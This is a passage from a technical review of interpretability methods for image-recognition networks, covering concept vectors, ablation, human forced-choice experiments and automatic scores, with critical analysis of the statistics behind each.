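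The gain from combining channels was two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images and five- to sixfold in networks trained without labels, for instance by tracking objects in video. Comparing networks by their best single channels therefore makes those trained without labels look worse than comparing them by directions would. If retraining raises the single-channel scores, running Net2Vec on the original and retrained networks would show whether the combinations also improved or the concepts only became concentrated in fewer channels.

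The direction learned for a concept depends on the task used to learn it. Fong and Vedaldi's "dog" vector for segmentation was closest to "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73), while their "dog" vector for classification was closest to "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Muzzles and paws appear in the same photographs as dogs, so a classifier of whole images can use them as evidence of a dog, whereas segmentation has to separate the dog's pixels from everything around them.

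### Unstable vectors

Even with the task fixed, a CAV changes with the images and starting weights used to train it. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measure this with

stability = separability × consistency.

Separability is the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for distinguishing the concept from the other tested concepts. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. Both factors are necessary, because a procedure that returned the same useless vector every time would be perfectly consistent.

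Mikriukov and colleagues trained each vector 15 times on "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots", with 80 images per concept. They compared three ways of feeding a layer to the classifier. These are the results for the middle of seven layers in ResNet-50.

| Weights in the vector | Separability | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 0.910 | 0.919 | 0.836 |
| One per position | 0.588 | 0.906 | 0.533 |
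| One per channel and position | 0.920 | 0.749 | 0.689 |

The bottom row is TCAV's original form, which flattens the layer, so a wheel in the lower left and a wheel in the upper right affect different weights. If nearly all the concept images show wheels near the bottom, the vector may miss wheels elsewhere, and a retrained network could score differently only because its class images are framed differently from the concept images. Averaging over positions removes this dependence, and here it made the vectors much more consistent with almost no loss of separability. The middle row shows that location alone identifies these textures poorly.

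More concept images also helped, though the gain from 60 to 80 was mostly small. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 60. A comparison between networks should use the same number of images for each, since a difference in stability could otherwise come from the number of images.

The gradient is a smaller source of instability. Mikriukov and colleagues averaged it over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and checked whether S(x) changed sign. In ResNet-50, the sign changed in fewer than 10% of cases at every layer, most often in the earliest one. At the last layer tested, no sign changed, and the 500 zebra photographs gave 500 positive and 1,000 negative values for the three concepts, as expected if one concept is positive for every image and the other two for none, as in the linear case described earlier. A TCAV score near the end of a network may therefore take few values other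 than 0 and 1.

The choice of layer can even reverse a conclusion. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) tested vectors for shapes on the Elements dataset. The classifiers used to find the vectors were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet judging by the TCAV score, "cross" seemed to have a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. To test whether the two vectors were equivalent, the researchers carried the first vector forward into the next layer and measured its distance from the second. The vectors were closer than random ones but did not match, and even an optimiser could not find a pair that did. The researchers speculate that each layer encodes a different component of the concept. Anyone comparing two networks at a single layer should therefore choose that layer before seeing the scores, or report all layers.

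### Entangled concepts and purity

A vector can be stable and still mix concepts. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. Such overlap distorts TCAV. Suppose the class score depends only on stripes, with gradient (1, 0), and the vector for "dotted" is (0.8, 0.6) because both concepts involve high-contrast textures. Then S(x) for "dotted" is 0.8 on every image. The t-test does not detect this problem because the overlap recurs in every run. Kim and colleagues partly address it by training a vector to separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones, which removes much of what the textures share.

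Overlap can be legitimate, because real concepts are correlated. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore measure whether a learned concept value reveals more about other concepts than that concept's true label does. They designed the measure for models with one learned value or vector per concept, but projecting a layer's activations onto a set of CAVs also gives one value per concept.

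For *k* concepts, they build a table of *k* × *k* entries. Entry (i, j) records how well a small non-linear classifier can predict concept *j* from the learned value for concept *i* alone. Its scale is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They build a second table from the true labels, and the oracle impurity score is

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of squared differences between the two tables).

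If "dog" and "wheel" are independent concepts, neither label predicts the other with an AUC above 0.5. If the learned dog value then predicts wheels with an AUC of 0.9 and everything else is perfect, one entry is off by 0.4 and the OIS is 0.4. If the dog label also predicted wheels with an AUC of 0.9, the same learned value would count as pure.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the idea on artificial concept values. In the clean version, each of five concepts had a random value between 0.95 and 1 when present and between 0 and 0.05 when absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices and used the choice of slice to encode which of the other four concepts were present. A cut-off at 0.5 identifies every concept correctly in both versions, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The clean values had an OIS of 0.047. By the definition of OIS, the impure values would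 score about 0.75 if a classifier fully decoded the slices.

The OIS detects leaks in one value at a time, while the niche impurity score detects information spread over several. It measures how well each concept can be predicted from the learned values that are not strongly correlated with it, and is about 0.5 when those values reveal nothing about the concept.

Because the OIS uses the correlations in the dataset as its standard, it can be low even when a vector detects the wrong concept. In the earlier example, where cars and wheels nearly always appear together, suppose the "wheel" vector detects only cars. It would score 0.9 for predicting wheels, compared with 1 for the wheel label, and 1 for predicting cars, compared with 0.9 for the wheel label. With a perfect "car" vector beside it, the OIS would be only 0.14, although the network has no representation of wheels.

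### Missing concepts and unfaithful explanations

Some systems build concept vectors into the classifier's decision. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested one such design, the post-hoc concept bottleneck, on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 200 bird species. The design projects the last pooled layer onto 112 concept vectors, such as "white throat", and one linear layer predicts the species from the projections. A concept's importance for an image is its projection multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.

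If the explanation is right, the most important concept should be visible in the photograph. It was visible in 55.4% of correctly classified photographs. The concept with the largest projection, ignoring the weights, was present in 85.4% of them, so the vectors detect concepts much better than the importance ranking suggests. Some of the misses may also be correct explanations, because a negative projection multiplied by a negative weight is positive. The absence of a white throat can therefore count in favour of a species, but the metric would treat this as an error.

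Results for location were worse. Aysel and colleagues mapped each concept's activity over the image, highlighted the region where it was strongest, and checked whether that region contained the centre of the relevant body part. The baseline is the fraction of the image that the region covers, since a randomly placed region would contain a given point with that probability.

| Share of the image highlighted | Body part inside, for the top concept | Random region |
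|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The concept maps are only slightly better than random regions, and a region placed anywhere on the bird might do as well. This is less surprising because the vectors come from pooled activations, so their training did not reward finding the right location. Aysel and colleagues also point to correlations between concepts as a cause. If grey legs usually occur with a particular plumage, the vector for "grey leg" can rely on the plumage.

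An explanation may name visible concepts and still misrepresent how the network gets from them to its prediction. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if a simple calculation from it reproduces the network's outputs. The paper's measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance for a class, adds up the products, and compares the resulting scores with the network's own scores across all classes. One of its two error figures is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

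Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on explanations of known quality, using a ResNet-50 that classifies objects. For the perfect explanation, they used the network's own final weights. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept directions as well. The first three numeric columns show how often the reconstructed top class matched the network's.

| Explanation | ICE measure | ConceptSHAP measure | SURF | SURF probability error |
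|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The ICE measure ignores the importances, so it cannot detect that they are random. The ConceptSHAP measure trains a network with a million parameters to map concepts back to activations, and it gave random concepts much higher scores than the perfect ones. A powerful decoder, like a large probe, can score well even on a poor input. Both failures are real, although the check somewhat favours SURF because the perfect explanation has exactly the linear form that SURF assumes.

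Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders were the most faithful, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE, which factorises activations into non-negative parts, agreed with the network's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. Two others had errors of 0.88 or more, no better than random explanations. SURF works only at the final layer, where the class scores are a linear function of the activations, so it cannot test claims about a network's middle layers.

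### Removing units and directions

For hidden layers, researchers can test use by intervention. In unit ablation, they set one channel's activation map to zero for every image, run the rest of the network as usual and record what changes. To ablate a direction v of length 1, they subtract the activations' component along it,

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit hardly affects a network's overall accuracy but seriously damages accuracy on a few classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some for none.

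Bau and colleagues applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to distinguish ski resorts from other scenes.

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
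| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 20 of the 512 units (4%) almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and reduced overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a unit's importance because it averages over 365 classes. Even if removing a unit took one class from perfect accuracy to zero, the average would fall by only 0.27 points. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced overall accuracy to 2.1%, so the 20 units are far from sufficient for the whole task.

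These results show that the classifier uses the units, but not that it uses them as detectors of the concepts in their labels. A unit matched to "snow" might matter for recognizing ski resorts because of its activations at the many positions below Network Dissection's threshold. A more specific test would compare how much removing the unit lowers accuracy on ski resort images with and without visible snow.

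A concept can also be readable from a layer without having any effect on the output. Suppose one channel detects dogs, but the next layer has zero weight on it. A probe can then read "dog" perfectly, even though ablating the channel doesn't change the output. If retraining raises probe accuracy for "dog", it may only have added information that the classifier doesn't use. TCAV would also show no effect here, because the derivative along the dog channel is zero.

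TCAV and ablation can disagree when a response saturates. Suppose the class score equals the wheel channel's value, capped at 1, and the value is 2. TCAV uses the derivative, which is zero because slightly increasing the value doesn't change the score. Ablation removes the channel, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Removing one unit at a time can miss a concept that the network uses, because other units may detect the same concept. Suppose two channels both detect dogs and the class score is their sum, capped at 1. An image of a dog that activates both at strength 1 still gets the full score after either channel is removed, and the score drops only when both are removed. Redundancy also complicates comparisons between networks, because widening a layer may create more copies of each detector. Removing any one copy would then have a smaller effect, even though the concept matters as much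 as before. It would be fairer to remove all the units that match a concept at once, and to remove the same number of random units as a control.

Ablation can also err in the other direction, by creating activations that no photograph would produce. Suppose one channel is 1 for indoor scenes and 0 for outdoor ones, and another is the reverse. Their sum is always 1, so a later unit that computes max(0, 1 − indoor − outdoor) is never active. Ablating the indoor channel gives (0, 0) on indoor photographs and switches that unit on. Any resulting change in the output comes partly from a unit that normally plays no role. Ablating a direction can also create impossible activations. Removing the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from the activations (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), but a channel that sets negative values to zero can never produce −0.6.

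Kumar and Ahuja give unnatural activations and incomplete removal as reasons to abandon deletion as a measure of faithfulness. Zero may not mean "concept absent", and setting a value to zero may disturb other concepts. Their argument draws on research that deleted pixels, and their experiment with random explanations didn't include a deletion measure, so they have not shown how large the error is for hidden units. Giving up ablation would also leave few ways to test whether the classifier uses a concept in the middle of the network, where SURF does not apply. A more careful form of ablation replaces a unit's activations with values it takes on other images and averages over many replacements. This takes more computation, and it can still create unnatural combinations if the replacements are chosen without regard to the activations of other channels.

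## Testing whether people can understand a unit

Researchers find out whether people can tell what a unit responds to by showing them images that activate it, then testing what they can predict. Ablation doesn't measure this, though it can show that a classifier needs the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) introduced the form of test that most later studies adopted.

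### One trial of the forced-choice test

In each trial, a participant sees two panels of example images for one unit. The right-hand panel has nine images that activate the unit strongly, and the left-hand panel has nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, the queries. Only one activates the unit strongly, and the participant has to pick it. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, which would average 50% with guessing.

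The invented channel 3, for example, responds to glints. Its right-hand panel might show wet roads and chrome bumpers, and its left-hand panel sheep and cows. If the queries are a polished car and a goat, a participant who has noticed the glints will pick the car and be marked correct, but so will one who has only noticed that the animals are in the left-hand panel.

The test needs no labelled concepts, so it avoids Network Dissection's vocabulary problem. It also produces no description of the unit.

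Borowski and colleagues compared kinds of example images and found that ordinary photographs, which they had included as a simple baseline, helped people more than synthetic images. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Synthetic images are appealing because photographs mix features together. A unit for feathers will have birds among its strongest photographs, and a viewer cannot rule out that the unit responds to beaks or blue sky. Participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images. They did better with photographs in most layers, and both experts and lay people were also faster and more confident with them.

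### Nine networks and no effect of scale

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on nine models with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some shared an architecture but differed in training. One ResNet-50, for example, was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and another, a CLIP model, on 400 million captioned images.

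The researchers drew 84 units from each model, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the wide late layers would not dominate the sample. Each unit received 30 answers, each from a different person. Each participant completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five easy ones to catch anyone not paying attention. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

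With natural images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, the smallest and one of the oldest, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer both scored lower than it did.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Zimmermann and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered practically relevant. In their pilot, the standard deviation was 0.15. If scores vary that much from unit to unit, the standard error of the difference between two models with 84 units each is

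0.15 × √(2/84) = 0.023,

and a true difference of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. The results are good evidence against a large benefit of scale, but they can't rank models that are a few points apart.

These results also contrast with the ranking from Network Dissection, in which ResNet and DenseNet had the most unique detectors and GoogLeNet came well behind. People found GoogLeNet's units at least as easy to understand as those of ResNet and DenseNet. The two results are compatible because the detector count increases with the width of a layer, while the human score is an average over units. The sampled layers also differ, since Network Dissection ranked the networks by their last convolutional layer. A higher detector count after widening a network therefore does not predict that its typical unit will be clearer to people.

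An average over a whole model can also hide differences between its layers. In most models, a layer's position was only weakly related to its score. But in the two CLIP models, later layers scored clearly higher than earlier ones, and this correlation was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so. If so, a study that tested only late layers might report an improvement that the model as a whole does not have.

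One of the models, a ResNet-50 trained to be adversarially robust, is relevant to claims about retraining. Adversarial robustness means that small pixel changes designed to fool the network have less effect. With synthetic examples, people did substantially better on this network than on the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than on every other model except GoogLeNet. A plausible reason is that gradient ascent on an ordinary network tends to find noisy patterns that excite the unit but don't look like anything recognizable, and a robust network has fewer of them. Even for the robust network, natural images helped people far more than synthetic ones.

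Part of the gain may therefore come from the synthetic images rather than the units, and only a test with both kinds of image can separate the two effects. GoogLeNet's good result with synthetic images also needs caution, because researchers had developed the method mostly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings separately for each unit, but they could not revisit every design choice.

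### Queries that activate the unit less strongly

The standard test uses the images that activate a unit most strongly. To make 20 trials for a unit, Zimmermann and colleagues used the top 180 photographs as examples and the next 20 as queries. These 200 photographs are the top 0.016% of the roughly 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set.

A harder version of the experiment, run on ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, used the same kind of examples but query images that activated the unit less strongly, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of its activations. Even at the 99th percentile, where about 12,800 photographs still activate the unit more strongly, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Some units that people seemed to understand well, based on high scores in the easier version, also became much harder to predict.

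One objection is that the milder queries might reflect a different kind of behaviour, which the examples could not have revealed. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This only partly answers the objection, because a unit that responds to dogs at full strength and to wheels at half strength can also have a smooth distribution. The manual inspection of clustered explanations described earlier found that most units respond to unrelated things somewhere in their range. For such a unit, the fall in accuracy reflects a real property of the unit, which is that its strongest images do not represent the rest. The two queries are also closer together in activation, which makes the choice harder even for a unit that responds to only one subject.

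Two networks could therefore score the same at the top of the range but differently below it. A study that claims its units are clearer would be more convincing if it reported results for at least one of the milder levels.

### Single channels against learned directions

A unit that mixes unrelated features will confuse people even if its layer encodes each feature cleanly. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; later revised as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*) used the forced-choice test to compare single channels with directions learned from the same layer.

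The researchers started with 80 units of ResNet-50. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They then ranked a common pool of 2,900 images twice, once by the unit's activation and once by the direction's, and built trials from each ranking. Each participant saw either only trials for units or only trials for directions.

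The second experiment dealt with the shortcut from the goat example. If the left-hand panel is full of monkeys, a participant can reject the query image that shows a monkey without understanding the unit. The researchers therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, using broader categories where necessary. The third experiment repeated this on VGG-16. In all, 392 people successfully completed the three experiments.

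| Experiment | Learned directions | Single channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard trials | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG-16, categories matched | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The directions scored significantly higher each time. Matching the categories widened the gap on ResNet-50 from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the advantage. However, Colin and colleagues inspected the trials by hand and concluded that their control had only partly removed the problem. The directions also became easier to understand in deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16), while the single channels showed no significant trend after correction for multiple tests.

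The comparison favours the directions in one respect, because it sets each unit against only one of the ten directions that the factorisation found in the unit's strongest images. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction may cover only the cats, and a set of cat photographs is naturally more coherent than a mixture. Explaining everything the unit does would require understanding the other directions too, which the experiment did not test. The experiment supports the claim that a confusing unit often contains a clear pattern. It is weaker evidence that a dictionary learned for a whole layer would be equally clear, a question Colin and colleagues leave to future work.

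Changing the axes also changed how the two networks compared. With directions, ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG-16 (85.1% against 81.5%, p = 0.016). With single channels, there was no significant difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition because its directions were spread over more channels. Spread alone can't show this, as the rotated dog and wheel detectors illustrate. In the published abstract, they call ResNet-50's representations only "potentially more superposed".

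The first version of the paper also concluded that the network relies significantly more on the directions than on single channels. In the revision, the difference was not significant for ResNet-50 (p = 0.36) and was small for VGG-16. The case for directions therefore rests on people understanding them better.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result with a much simpler change of axes, finding that AlexNet's principal components are more interpretable than its units. Because principal components are perpendicular, switching to them amounts to a rotation. A random rotation of AlexNet removed most of its matches with labelled concepts, but a well-chosen rotation may help people understand the network.

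Two runs of the standard experiment also give a rough idea of how much scores vary between laboratories. Colin and colleagues measured 78.8% for nearly the same ResNet-50 units on which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured about 83%. The two studies recruited participants from different platforms and used photographs from different parts of ImageNet, and some of the units came from a neighbouring layer. Colin and colleagues reasonably call their result a replication, but the gap of four points is as large as many of the differences between networks. Comparing a retrained network's score with a published score for the original would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of retraining.

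### The score without informative examples

In the baselines of Colin and colleagues' 2026 study, people beat chance without informative examples on both ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). The elimination shortcut probably explains this too, since the weakly activating panel was still intact and participants could use it to rule out the wrong query.

Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which reverses the published order. Subtraction is only one possible correction, however. Suppose people solve a share *b* of trials without useful examples, and the examples let them solve a share *u* of the rest. Their accuracy is then b + (1 − b)u, which gives

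u = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy without informative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Points above baseline, divided by the room left | 0.57 | 0.57 |

(Colin and colleagues report 27 points for the transformer, presumably from unrounded figures.) ResNet-50 is ahead on raw scores, the transformer is ahead after subtraction, and the two tie after division. A network with a high baseline has less room to improve, which division takes into account and subtraction doesn't. But division assumes that examples never mislead anyone who would otherwise have been right. The data don't show which correction is better, and the ranking depends on which one is used.

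The reversal is also within the margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals for the two baselines and for ResNet-50's published score each extend about two points either way. If the transformer's published score is equally uncertain, its 3.4-point lead after subtraction has a margin of about ±4. The original three-point lead was no more secure. The control does show that the baselines differ, by 6.4 points with a margin of about ±3. Retraining could therefore raise a network's score by several points merely by making the wrong answer easier to rule out.

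Whether this should count as an error depends on what the score is for. Someone who can say that a unit is never active on monkeys knows something about it, but this helps little in explaining why the unit is active on a particular photograph, which is usually the purpose of studying units.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong option. In both, a participant sees a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

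The first task measures localizability. The participant sees a new photograph and clicks where the feature should be active. The researchers look up the heatmap's value at that point and compute *p*, the share of the photograph's pixels with a value no higher. They also compute p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

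A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, and a click on one with the highest value scores 1. Colin and colleagues say this anchors the score to chance, so that features with concentrated heatmaps are on the same scale as those with diffuse ones. The invented cases below show the formula applied to each kind.

| Where the participant clicks | Diffuse heatmap (p_μ = 0.5) | Concentrated heatmap (p_μ = 0.9) |
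|---|---|---|
| p = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| p = 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average over random clicks | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The last row comes from averaging the formula over all pixels, which gives 0.75 − 0.5p_μ. Random clicking therefore scores 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the average. It scores lower on concentrated heatmaps, so the formula is stricter for features that occupy a small area.

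In practice, people also tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and the researchers selected features that matter for classifying that object. A participant who ignored the examples might therefore do fairly well. Colin and colleagues report no control with uninformative examples for this task, although such a control exposed the problem with the old task.

The second task measures semanticity. The participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the description's plausibility by cutting out the most active region of each of the nine photographs and using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the description is to the cut-outs. Descriptions of other features would score 0.19 on average. The researchers also use a language model to measure agreement, which is the similarity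 between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

### Results for six vision transformers

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final representation. To choose comparable features, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 photographs for every model and picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. The table shows median scores, with localizability in per cent. The researchers also scored the same clicks using HSIC, a second heatmap method.

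| Model | Training | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
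| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is about the same size as the four models trained without labels, but it scores higher than all of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that these newer, more general models are less interpretable. Both tasks support this conclusion, which is a good reason to take it seriously because the tasks have little in common.

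The size of the gap is less certain. ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points with RISE but by only 1.4 with HSIC, which also places DINOv3 and CLIP above ViT-S. The paper describes the two rankings as highly correlated, but with six models the correlation of 0.71 is not significant (p = 0.11). DINOv2 and SigLIP come last with both methods, so the evidence against them is stronger.

Plausibility has a similar weakness, because CLIP scores the descriptions and is also one of the models being evaluated. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models. ViT-S and ViT-B stayed ahead of the other four evaluated models whichever model did the scoring. Among those four, CLIP ranked first when CLIP did the scoring, but fell well behind both DINO models when BLIP did. The ranking of the models trained without labels therefore depends partly on which model does the scoring.

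Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. In the forced-choice data, however, more confident answers to natural images were more often correct for almost all models. Confidence may therefore help identify good answers within a model without showing which models are clearer. This limit matters when a researcher finds that a retrained network's features look more meaningful, because that judgement compares models.

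Models with more concentrated heatmaps scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91 for localizability. The scoring formula probably doesn't explain this, since it is stricter with concentrated heatmaps. In the forced-choice test, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relation between an individual unit's score and how localised its activation was. Compact features may mainly be easier to point to, but that would not explain why plausibility also rose with concentration.

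Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a model's capability because they found no significant correlation with its performance, but six models are too few to show this. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. All six correlations with classification and segmentation performance were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

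The results apply only to autoencoder features of the last layer in models no larger than ViT-B, not to middle layers or single channels. The models also differ in both training data and objective, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The test takes its photographs and its ranking of important features from ImageNet classification, which may favour models trained to predict labels. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* is better suited to finding causes because people compare models of the same family with and without training to match human perception. Even then, each model needs its own autoencoder, whose features depend partly on the random seed, so a small difference is hard to attribute to the network.

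### More units or more answers per unit

Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 on human answers and estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. A study with a fixed budget must either test many units briefly or a few thoroughly.

If *N* units receive *T* answers each, the variance of the network's average score is approximately

σ_u²/N + σ_e²/(N × T),

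where σ_u is the standard deviation of the units' true scores and σ_e that of a single answer around its unit's true score. The budget fixes N × T and with it the second term. The first term shrinks only if *N* grows, so the best design for estimating an average is to test as many units as possible with one answer each.

Suppose the units' true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the budget allows 2,520 answers per network, as in the nine-model study. Testing 84 units with 30 answers each gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the network's mean accuracy. Testing 2,520 units once each would reduce it to 0.8 points.

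Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data and measured how much the average score varied. It varied by 0.014 with 30 units, by 0.006 with 60, and by 0.028 with all 80 units but only one image and three answers per unit. These designs used unequal numbers of answers, so the pilot supports the conclusion less strongly than the formula does. The figure for 60 units is also too low, because a sample of 60 out of 80 can't differ much from the whole. Judging by the smaller samples, the error with 60 units from a layer of thousands would be about 0.013.

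Claims about particular units still require many answers per unit. One answer per unit can show that the average changed after retraining, but not which units became clearer. With thirty answers, the estimate of a single unit's accuracy has a standard error of seven to nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a clear unit from an incomprehensible one but not to detect a modest improvement.

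## Automatic scores that replace labels or human judges

Human tests are too expensive to repeat after every change to a network. Testing all of GoogLeNet's units would cost an estimated $25,000, so testing ten retrained versions would cost $250,000. Automatic scores replace the participants with another trained model, which either compares images or predicts activations from a written description. The result then depends on that model as well as on the network under study.

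### A similarity model takes the forced-choice test

In 2023, Klindt and colleagues wrote a program that automates the forced-choice test. It compares both query images with the nine images that activate the unit most strongly and picks the query with the closest match. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the feature maps that a pretrained network such as AlexNet produces for two images. On ResNet-50, the program's choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers (an AUC of up to 0.71) but less well in later ones.

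The program's accuracy was often close to 100%, which made units hard to compare. Klindt and colleagues therefore used a simpler index, the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most strongly. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, directions found by k-means clustering had a higher index than single channels. Some of this gain is expected, because k-means groups images with similar activations and the index is higher for directions whose top images are alike. In the simulated test, the directions' advantage was largest when similarity was based on average colour and smallest when it was based on category.

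Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, which combines several vision models and learned from human judgements of which pictures look alike. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) also uses the panel of weakly activating images, which the earlier program ignored. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and the nine images in panel E. For the strongly activating panel E⁺ and the weakly activating panel E⁻,

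Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

With q⁺ as the correct query and q⁻ as the wrong one, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials. The next table applies the formula to the invented channel for glints, with invented similarities.

| Query | Similarity to wet roads and chrome | Similarity to sheep and cows | Δ |
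|---|---|---|---|
| Polished car (correct) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Goat | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The difference is 0.50, so p = σ(0.5α), which is above one half for any positive α. The goat accounts for 0.30 of that difference, which would remain even if the car resembled both panels equally. The MIS therefore includes the same elimination shortcut as the human test.

The constant α sets how confident the simulated participant is. The researchers chose it using human data on 5% of the tested units, so that the automatic scores would cover about the same range as human scores. This is partly why the two scores are at a similar level, but a single constant can't make them rank networks or units in the same order.

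Average MIS and human accuracy put the networks in matching order. Across 14 test conditions with nine networks, the correlation between the two was 0.98. For single units it was 0.80. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, so even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82.

The researchers then used the MIS to predict which untested units people would find easy or hard. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they took the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on the random units from the earlier study. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. Selecting extreme units inflates a correlation, but this is still a strong test because the researchers made their predictions before collecting any answers.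 It shows that the MIS is a good substitute for the forced-choice test, though it shares that test's weaknesses.

### What the score found in 835 networks

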